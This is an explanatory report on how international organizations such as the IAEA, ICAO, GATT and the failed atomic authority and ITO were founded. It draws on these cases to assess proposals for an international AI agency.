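# How international organizations were founded, and what that implies for an AI agency

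## What it takes to found an international organization

An international organization is a standing body that states set up by treaty or decision, with members, a governing organ and usually its own staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Governments founded these four through different political processes and gave them very different powers. Since 2023, diplomats, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed one or another of them as the model for an AI agency. In this report, an AI agency is an international organization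 with some power over how companies and states develop or use advanced AI.

### The legal definition

Lawyers agree on the core of what an international organization is but still argue about the wording. The International Law Commission, a group of jurists who draft and codify international law for the UN, defined it in the 2011 *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* as an organization "established by a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" that has its own international legal personality. Legal personality means the organization itself can sign treaties, claim immunity from national courts, bring claims and be held responsible for its own wrongs.

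In 2023 the Commission's drafting committee added that an organization must have at least one organ able to express a will distinct from that of its members. Paparinskis (2023), who chaired the committee, recounted the debate in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Some members thought legal personality was a sufficient test and found "distinct" and "will" unclear. Others thought an organization has personality only because it has a will of its own. The committee kept both legal personality and a distinct will as a compromise. A body has little will of its own if it can act only when every member agrees, but it clearly has some if its council decides by majority or its director can send out inspectors.

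An international organization differs from a company or a campaigning group because its founders create it under international law, not under the law of some country. Two states are enough to found one. August Reinisch's 2023 report for the United Nations notes that the International Court of Justice has treated a river commission with only Argentina and Uruguay as members as an international organization. The founders can call their agreement a convention, a charter or a statute. A few bodies have a basis in both national and international law. The Bank for International Settlements, for example, is a company under Swiss law, but it counts as an international organization because it serves public purposes and a treaty endorsed its creation. States need not be the only participants. In the International Labour Organization, each member state sends four delegates to the general conference,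 two from the government, one for employers and one for employees.

### Three ways to create one

States usually found an international organization by negotiating a founding treaty, which creates the organization and fixes its powers. The treaty can include obligations, inspection rights and budgets, but adding these makes the negotiations longer. There are faster methods. For example, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela created the oil exporters' organization OPEC by a resolution at a five-day conference in Baghdad in September 1960, and approved its statute the following January.

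An existing organization can also create a new one by its own decision. The UN General Assembly did this in 1966 with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which began as a subsidiary organ of the Assembly. The parent organization votes and lends its budget and staff, and nobody has to ratify anything. But it can hardly give the new body powers over states that it lacks itself. The Assembly moved to separate UNIDO from the UN in 1979, but UNIDO became fully independent, as a specialized agency with its own constitution, only in 1985. More recently, the UN's scientific panel on AI was created the same way, after governments agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

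Governments or regulators can also agree to meet regularly as an informal body, a standing group that has no founding treaty and issues non-binding standards. Its members may record their understanding in a memorandum, which needs no ratification, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, so a finance ministry or a central bank can often join without asking its parliament. It is unsettled whether an informal body is an international organization in the strict sense. Paparinskis reported that his committee left the status of organizations created by non-binding instruments to a later commentary. Informal bodies belong in the comparison because some have influenced national law more than many treaty-based organizations have.

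### From proposal to first operation

The treaty route begins with a proposal. It may come from a scientist or a minister, but it needs a sponsor state that takes it up, drafts terms and usually pays much of the early cost. A small group of governments then writes a text. No state has a formal veto at this stage, but a state that owns most of the technology in question has something close to one, since the others gain little from an agreement that leaves it out.

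Next, a conference adopts the treaty's text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. When governments negotiate inside an existing organization, its assembly normally adopts the text by resolution instead. A single objector cannot block the text under the two-thirds rule, but can if the negotiators have agreed to work by consensus, as they often do when they want every major power's support.

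A state that signs a treaty requiring ratification is not yet a party to it. Signing only obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the final consent, and the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A single legislature can undo years of diplomacy at this stage by refusing approval. Legally, its refusal keeps out only its own country, and the others may go ahead, but a new organization can fail in practice without its main sponsor.

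A treaty's drafters decide how many states must ratify it before it enters into force, and even then it binds only the states that have accepted it. Most multilateral treaties set a number. Some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, or a further waiting period. If a number is the only condition, no single state can block the treaty. If the treaty lists states that must ratify, each of them has a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the states on its list have not ratified it. If the drafters say nothing, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must consent, which gives each of them a veto.

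The time between a founding treaty's signature and its entry into force varies widely. According to dates in Reinisch's report, it was five weeks for the convention behind the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, eight and a half months for the World Trade Organization in 1994, more than four years for the World Tourism Organization, and almost nine years for the Common Fund for Commodities, whose founders signed in 1980.

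States can use the time before a treaty enters into force in two ways. They can agree to provisional application, which means acting on all or part of the treaty during that time. They can also set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff, drafts rules and builds facilities so that the organization can start work soon after the treaty takes effect. The organization then carries out its first operational act, such as publishing a standard or conducting an inspection. A single state can still obstruct its work at this stage by refusing entry to inspectors or withholding money, although the organization already exists by then.

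The other two routes skip most of these steps, which removes most of the points where a state could veto the new body. A state that loses a vote in the General Assembly can decline to help the new body but cannot stop it from forming. The founders of an informal body can leave out a reluctant government.

A treaty organization that starts with modest powers may have to go through much of the founding process again when its members want to strengthen it. Amending a treaty takes the same formalities as making it, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, and if the text has no amendment clause, all parties must agree. How easily an organization can grow therefore depends partly on what its founders write into the original treaty. They can begin with a framework treaty that sets general aims and later negotiate protocols, which are separate agreements with specific duties. States did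 this with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. An optional protocol lets some states accept further duties without binding the rest. Founders can also give a council the power to adopt new rules by vote.

### A ladder of powers

"Regulation" covers too many things to be of much use in comparing organizations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates eight functions that international bodies might perform for AI, including building consensus on risks, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. For the history of founding, a list of six powers, ordered roughly by how much a state gives up, is more convenient.

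| Power | What the organization does | What a member state concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Reports to governments on what is known | Very little; the findings may embarrass it |
| Setting voluntary standards | Recommends how states or firms should act | Nothing in law, though pressure to conform can be strong |
| Reviewing compliance | Judges how far members follow the standards, often from their own reports | Privacy about its record |
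| Inspecting | Sends its own staff or instruments to check the facts | Some control over who enters its facilities |
| Making binding rules | Adopts obligations that members must follow in law | Freedom to set its own policy on the matter |
| Imposing penalties | Punishes breaches, for instance by suspending rights | Protection from the consequences of a breach |

A body with only the first power in the table is a scientific panel. Organizations do not have to acquire the powers in this order, and several have skipped some.

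The IPCC only assesses evidence. ICAO sets standards and audits how well states apply them, and its standards are close to binding because a state that departs from one has to notify the organization. The IAEA uses safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures, to detect the diversion of nuclear material, but its advice on reactor safety is largely voluntary. The OPCW also inspects, but states themselves wrote the central rule it verifies, the ban on chemical weapons, into the founding treaty.

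Few international organizations carry out inspections, and even fewer can impose penalties. An article in Lawfare calls the IAEA "somewhat unique" in the weight of its monitoring and verification work. The IAEA and the OPCW can suspend some of a member's rights, but heavier penalties are up to the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. Siegele, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, describes the IAEA as "a nuclear cop", which fits its inspections but not its limited power to punish. Brundage similarly argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that audits against minimum standards could give competing AI developers some breathing room but would not end conflict between states.

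### The proposal for an AI agency

The best-known proposal for an AI agency dates from May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. That July, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed calls for a new AI body in a speech to the Security Council and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models, though their powers have very little in common. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) chose the IPCC as their model in *Proposal for an International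 Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The group included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Less than a year after the OpenAI proposal, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, thought the search for a single institution had already faded. They expected several overlapping institutions, starting from non-binding agreements because treaties take too long. The nuclear comparison is still in use, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private firms do much of the research and that AI is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for example by showing what is unlikely to work.

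Many who eventually want an agency would start with a scientific panel and add powers later. In an interview for The Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the world start with something like the IPCC "and then build up from there". He hoped an international safety laboratory would come next, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA that audits, as OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis* also reported. The UN now has its panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In November, Guterres urged governments to use the panel and a new UN dialogue on AI to work toward a framework for managing risk "backed by credible and independent oversight", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief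 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted it within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

Siegele offers some general support for this approach by remarking that international bodies "often start small". The European physics laboratory CERN began in unused offices in Copenhagen, and the IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979, but an organization with modest premises can still have strong powers. A better argument is that governments will find it easier to agree on rules if they share an account of the danger. Tony Oweke makes a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, pointing to climate change and biodiversity as fields where scientific assessments helped to bring about collective action. Even if that is right, it leaves open who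 acquires the powers. A panel might grow into a regulator, or its reports might move states to found a separate organization while the panel stays as it was. Regulators may also have come before the panels or had unrelated origins. The founding cases can be used to test the claim that a scientific panel can be the first step toward regulatory powers.

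## Two organizations that failed at founding: atomic control in 1946 and trade in 1948

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States sponsored two international organizations with far-reaching powers, and neither opened. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The International Trade Organization (ITO) would have administered rules on tariffs, import quotas, cartels and many other matters. Governments never agreed on a treaty for the atomic authority. Fifty-three governments signed the final act of the conference that adopted a treaty for the ITO, but almost none ratified the treaty.

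### Why inspection alone would not do

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the UN take up the control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, on condition that the new body answer to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. In January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution (Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The commission had twelve members and could only study the problem and make recommendations.

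Washington expected the other delegations to wait for an American plan, but it did not have one. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the job to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. They finished in under eight weeks. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, they first unanimously rejected the obvious idea, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors.

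Their main reason was that building a power reactor and building a bomb require mostly the same steps. If countries may mine uranium, enrich it and run large reactors, inspectors have to work out whether a lawful plant is serving an unlawful purpose. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual employees as well as instruments and accounts. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle unknown to them. Few good scientists would want such a job. Each visit would also openly question the host government's good faith, while mutual suspicion gave every country a motive to start a secret programme.

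The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from individual countries. Their Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do other research, make radioactive isotopes and eventually run power reactors, all under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because the existence of any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority's control would itself be illegal. The Authority's own research would attract able staff and keep it up to date with the technology. It would spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

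The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so that controlling uranium meant controlling the whole field. It also relied on "denaturing", the idea that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative technical fix that later experience has not supported.

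The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and they proposed no penalties. They saw the Authority as a way to warn other countries. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, a government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons.

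### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes. His version, which he presented to the commission on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

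His main addition, made in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), was to call for penalties on any state that possessed a bomb, separated bomb material, seized the Authority's property, interfered with its work or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

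Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. The veto clause also reversed American policy. As Wu points out, the United States had insisted on a veto during the negotiations on the UN Charter because it would not let others order American forces to fight. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause would make little practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and the other parties could go to war without a Security Council vote. Baruch had made much of the negotiation depend on a provision of doubtful value, and it gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to object.

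### Soviet counter-proposal and deadlock

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any, so it alone would have to disarm. The commission would then work out how to check compliance, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In August, according to a contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

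While the US government was offering to share atomic technology, it was also trying to preserve its monopoly. At the end of July 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until effective safeguards existed. Even Britain, a partner in building the bomb, lost access. The act also made it nearly impossible to hand American weapons to an international body without new legislation. The United States, Britain and Canada tried to buy up the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, and for several years they got almost all of it.

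The commission did make progress on the science. Its Scientific and Technical Committee reported in October 1946 that it found no basis in the available facts for thinking that effective control was technologically unfeasible. The committee expressly set aside whether control was politically feasible. The Soviet member called the report's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete. The report was an early test of the hope that a shared scientific assessment will lead to regulation, and it did not change either government's position on who should give up what, and when.

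On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune, in an article found in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called it a "historic agreement on major principles". But the report had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

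The Soviet position shifted somewhat. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to documents from his files discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of reporting and inspection. Fischer considers it somewhat like the one most states accepted two decades later under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that it would have covered the superpowers too. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. A Soviet amendment that year would also have let inspectors make decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu considers this a missed chance to find out what the Soviet Union would accept.

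In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached a stalemate. It suspended its discussions in November 1949, after about 200 sessions. The Soviet Union had carried out its first atomic test three months earlier. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why atomic control failed

One explanation is that the Americans asked for too much. Fischer argues that neither Stalin nor the rulers of many other countries would have given an international body so much power. The ten votes in the commission are weak evidence against him, since most of the governments that cast them had no nuclear programme to give up and had not yet been asked to ratify anything. But the plan's ambition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans also rejected a much more modest system that the Soviet Union offered in 1947.

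Another explanation is that the order of steps was unacceptable to the side without the bomb. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan would make it give up both before the United States gave up anything. The order the Soviet Union proposed was likewise unacceptable to the United States, which would have had to give up the bomb first. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, American officials saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was rapidly demobilizing. A better sequence might have brought the two sides closer, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any could have produced an agreement.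 Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union.

The third explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any agreement that kept him from getting the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. A recollection that late is not decisive, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the crash programme is strong evidence, and makes this the most convincing of the three explanations.

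American policy might have been enough to prevent agreement even with a different Soviet leader. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have helped, and that agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers.

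Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about other powerful technologies, including AI. They are struck that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world officially proposed to give it up. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb and the sense that ordinary politics had failed. But much of the support for the proposal was shallow or cynical. Secrecy also left officials badly informed. A US war plan of January 1946 was based on having 196 atomic bombs when there were about seven. Technical experts shaped the proposal but lost control of it to people with more political influence.

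The paper acknowledges the familiar objections to the comparison with AI, about private firms and detection, and adds that there may be no equivalent of Hiroshima to make the danger plain before governments have to act. Because this is a single case, the paper advises readers to learn from how the participants behaved and to put less weight on the outcome.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The more modest International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and which opened in 1957, fits that view. But both superpowers had the bomb by 1953, so the agency's founders no longer had to persuade the United States to give up a monopoly or the Soviet Union to forgo the weapon.

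### The trade charter that Congress never voted on

The ITO got much further. The United States published proposals for it in December 1945, and a UN preparatory committee drafted a charter in London, New York and Geneva over the next two years. Delegates from 56 countries, not including the Soviet Union, then met in Havana from November 1947 to March 1948. On 24 March 1948, 53 countries signed the conference's final act, which fixed the text of the Havana Charter but did not bind them to it. Argentina and Poland refused to sign.

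The charter had 106 articles. Besides tariffs and quotas, it dealt with employment, economic development, foreign investment, cartels and agreements to stabilize commodity prices. Each member would have one vote, and the organization could let a country withdraw trade benefits from another that had broken the rules.

The charter's breadth helped attract signatures in Havana but lost it support in the United States. Poorer countries had won permission to protect new industries, in some cases with import quotas. Britain kept its preferential tariffs within the Commonwealth, and countries short of foreign currency could restrict imports. American industries that depended on tariffs feared competition and opposed the charter. Many exporters and investors, who might have been expected to support it, opposed it because it had so many exceptions. The National Foreign Trade Council, the US Chamber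 of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers all came out against it. They objected in particular that the investment clauses gave American companies too little protection against expropriation, and that the United States would have only one vote.

Truman sent the charter to Congress in April 1949. By then the administration was putting its political effort into aid to Europe and the North Atlantic alliance. A House committee held hearings in the spring of 1950, but neither chamber voted. After the Korean War broke out that June, trade became even less of a priority, and in December the State Department announced that it would not submit the charter again.

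The charter could enter into force without American acceptance, once a majority of the signatories or, after a year, twenty of them had accepted it. But the others were waiting for the United States, the world's largest economy, to accept first. Liberia accepted the charter unconditionally, and Australia accepted it on condition that the United States and Britain did too.

### A provisional agreement that lasted 47 years

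The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived because it was kept separate from the ITO charter. While the charter was still in draft, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva and protected them with a short set of trade rules taken largely from the draft. They finished on 30 October 1947 and expected the ITO to take over the agreement. The Americans were in a hurry because the law that allowed the president to cut tariffs without going back to Congress would expire in June 1948.

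Eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, put the agreement into effect on 1 January 1948 through a protocol of provisional application. Under the protocol, they fully applied the tariff cuts and the rule against discriminating between trading partners. They applied most of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could withdraw on 60 days' notice. So no legislature had to change a law before the agreement could start. But this also meant that older laws that conflicted with the rules could remain in place for decades.

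GATT was a treaty without an organization. It had "contracting parties" instead of members, and it borrowed its secretariat from the preparatory commission that the Havana conference had set up for the ITO. In 1955 the parties drafted plans for a small organization to administer the agreement, but Congress declined to approve that as well. The parties still completed eight rounds of negotiations, and their number had grown to 128 by the end of 1994.

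Enforcement was weaker. Panels could rule on disputes, but the losing country could block the ruling, and the parties authorized retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which opened on 1 January 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The ITO's provisions on employment, cartels and commodity prices were never revived.

### Rivalry and ratification

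| | Atomic Development Authority | International Trade Organization | GATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | March 1946, after a call for UN action in November 1945 | December 1945 | December 1945, as part of the ITO proposals |
| Agreed text | None | March 1948 | October 1947 |
| Entry into force | Never | Never | Never; provisional application from January 1948 |
| First operational act | None | None | Tariff cuts, January 1948 |

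Both failed organizations depended on a single sponsor, the United States, whose negotiators promised more than Congress was likely to support. Both plans also included many provisions in one founding treaty, which gave opponents many reasons to object.

The atomic plan failed because of rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Willing states could not go ahead without the Soviet Union, since a control system that left it out would not have controlled the danger. Trade rules were useful even to a small group, so the Soviet Union's absence did little harm. The obstacle to the trade organization was the US Congress. Trade rules could be applied provisionally without its approval because the president already had the authority to cut tariffs. Provisional application would not have helped atomic control, because the two governments disagreed about the first step.

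## The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953–1957

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, hardly anyone in the US government still expected to abolish atomic bombs by treaty. Less than five years later, both superpowers belonged to the IAEA, which had the right to inspect some nuclear plants. Its founders reached agreement by asking for much less than the Baruch Plan had required. They offered states help with nuclear technology and made inspection a condition of that help, so a government that wanted neither could join and take on almost no obligations.

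### A bank for nuclear fuel

In 1952 the State Department appointed a panel under Robert Oppenheimer, which advised the government to tell the public frankly how dangerous the arms race was becoming. Eisenhower asked an aide, C. D. Jackson, to draft a speech that would do this, but Jackson's first versions described only catastrophe. Fischer, who took part in the later negotiations, traces the hopeful part of the speech to September 1953, when Eisenhower apparently thought of a common pool of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel either a reactor or a bomb.

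Eisenhower presented the idea to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The main nuclear powers, which had to include the Soviet Union, would give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to peaceful uses, especially electricity for countries short of power. Eisenhower also hoped that these contributions would gradually reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side could deliver a knock-out blow. He argued that work could begin quickly because countries would not first have to agree on a worldwide inspection system.

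There were other motives. The State Department's confidential *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet propaganda campaign to ban nuclear weapons. American companies were also beginning to fear losing nuclear business to the British and Canadians.

The proposal had little chance of achieving disarmament. Fischer calls it a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to shrink their arsenals. Instead, between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

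### The Soviet condition

On 11 January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed private talks to the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet government replied eight days later that it would take part only if every second meeting dealt with an unconditional pledge not to use nuclear weapons. In March Dulles sent an outline of the agency. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, mostly ignored the outline in his answer of 27 April and insisted that governments agree on the pledge first.

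Molotov also criticized the plan itself. He said that the amounts states were likely to deposit were too small to slow the production of weapons, and that reactors that generate electricity also produce plutonium, so spreading them around the world would increase the material available for bombs. He was right on both points. Gerard Smith, an American official, recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop such material from spreading, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

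On 1 May the United States retreated from the claim that the bank would bring about disarmament. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, write in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that Dulles told Molotov the proposal "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". He added that the United States would go ahead with other countries if the Soviet Union stayed out. The threat was credible because, unlike the control system proposed in 1946, an agency that handed out nuclear fuel and advice could do much of its work without the Soviet Union.

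The Soviet position softened over the following months, and in a note of 29 November 1954 the Soviet government agreed that talks on peaceful uses need not wait for the pledge. By then the Americans had started talks without the Soviet Union.

### Eight states write a draft

The United States first approached Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters, and then brought in France. Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal joined as producers of uranium. State Department officials considered adding India and Brazil, because the group had no members from Asia or Latin America and only South Africa from Africa, but they decided that eight countries was already a large number for drafting a treaty.

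Without Soviet deposits, a bank would have drawn down only Western stocks, so it had little point. On 5 November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a "clearing house", which would match states that wanted nuclear material with states willing to supply it but hold none itself. A month later the Assembly voted unanimously, with Soviet support, to endorse creating an agency.

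Morehead Patterson, who led the negotiations for the United States, wanted to get the agency working quickly. He kept the draft to a broad framework and left awkward details, such as the location of the headquarters, for the agency to settle later. Britain supplied the first text, and the British, Americans and Canadians revised it together. Their March 1955 version allowed the agency to be either a bank or a clearing house, so they did not have to predict what the Soviet Union would do.

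The eight planned to agree on a text, create the agency and only then invite others to join. Eight ratifications would have been enough, provided three came from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

### Geneva and the competition to supply reactors

From 8 to 20 August 1955 the UN held a scientific conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which the United States had proposed the year before. About 1,500 delegates attended and presented more than 1,000 papers. Soviet scientists met Western colleagues outside the Soviet Union for the first time since the war. Governments competed to release secrets, and France even published the method for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Apart from the design of the bomb, only uranium enrichment remained secret.

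The mood at the conference was euphoric. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, predicted that scientists would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter". After the conference, many governments started nuclear research programmes and took more interest in the proposed agency. The scientists had increased support for an international organization by advertising the benefits it would provide, and no one had asked them to assess the dangers.

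Governments could also get reactors without the agency. Congress relaxed the secrecy rules of the McMahon Act in 1954, and in May 1955 the United States signed its first agreement under the new law, with Turkey. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic energy to the "power-starved nations" of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". The United States insisted on a right to inspect what it supplied, while the Soviet Union asked only for a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel.

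### The Soviet Union joins

On 18 July 1955, three weeks before the Geneva conference, the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. It still seemed to want a clearing house, but on 1 October it accepted the eight-nation draft as a basis for talks and supported an agency that would hold fissile material and employ its own inspectors.

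Between 22 and 27 August, specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia discussed how to detect the diversion of material from peaceful reactors to weapons. The American physicist Isidor Rabi reported afterwards that the Soviet experts had shown no special enthusiasm for an agency or for inspection, though they did not deny that inspection could work. The State Department thought the meeting might have helped to change Soviet minds. The talks may have influenced what kind of agency the Soviet government would accept, but they cannot explain why it agreed to negotiate, because it had done so a month earlier.

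Meanwhile, other governments had complained in the General Assembly that the eight were writing a treaty for everyone else to sign. In response, the eight agreed to hold an international conference on the final text. In October the United States also invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil into the drafting group, partly to stop the Soviet government from calling its own meeting.

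The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. With the Soviet Union present, the plan again centred on the bank. Their text, published as the State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), provided for depots and forbade the agency to concentrate large amounts of fissile material in any one country or region. The agency could limit how much ordinary uranium it accepted but not how much fissile material, since refusing deposits would have defeated the purpose of reducing stockpiles. But a state could also keep its contribution at home until the agency told it where to send the material, in which case the agency would be acting as a clearing house rather than a bank.

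### A conference under the sponsors' rules

Eighty-two states met at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956. The United States had invited only members of the UN and its specialized agencies, which excluded the People's Republic of China and East Germany. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India objected unsuccessfully to the exclusion of the People's Republic, which did not join the agency until 1984.

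The twelve had drafted the rules of procedure as well as the treaty. An amendment needed the support of two thirds of the participating states, and delegations had to submit their proposals by midnight on 2 October, the eighth working day. If all 82 states voted, the twelve needed only 16 allies to defeat any change. They also argued that their text was a delicate balance that would collapse if any part of it were changed. Both the American and Soviet delegates said this, which must have discouraged any delegation hoping to play one superpower against the other.

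The rule probably did more to deter amendments than to defeat them in a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed more seats for Africa and the Middle East on the agency's governing board. The vote was 26 to 26 with 18 abstentions, so the proposal would have failed under simple majority rule too. Sponsors of several other amendments withdrew them or did not press for a vote. Changes passed easily when the twelve had no strong objection, and the conference adopted about half of the amendments it voted on.

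Bechhoefer and Stein recommended this procedure for future treaties, with a small group that includes the states with the most at stake writing the draft, and a conference of all prospective members able to change it only by a two-thirds vote. This is efficient, but most of the bargaining is over before most states arrive. In this case, the twelve had already settled much of what mattered to them.

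### Who would sit on the board

The drafters gave most of the power to a Board of Governors. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, could reject the Board's budget and return it with recommendations, but could not rewrite it. The Board alone would approve inspection agreements, appoint inspectors and decide whether a state had broken its obligations. Governments expected the agency to control scarce fuel and valuable technology, so they cared a great deal about who sat on the Board.

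The eight states first considered weighting votes by each state's contribution, but their experts could not find a way to compare contributions of different materials. They also considered naming permanent members, but all eight asked to be permanent, which was too many if the Soviet Union and India were to join later. Their draft of August 1955 had a board of 16, with five seats for the leading contributors of fissile material and technical help, five for uranium producers and six for elected members.

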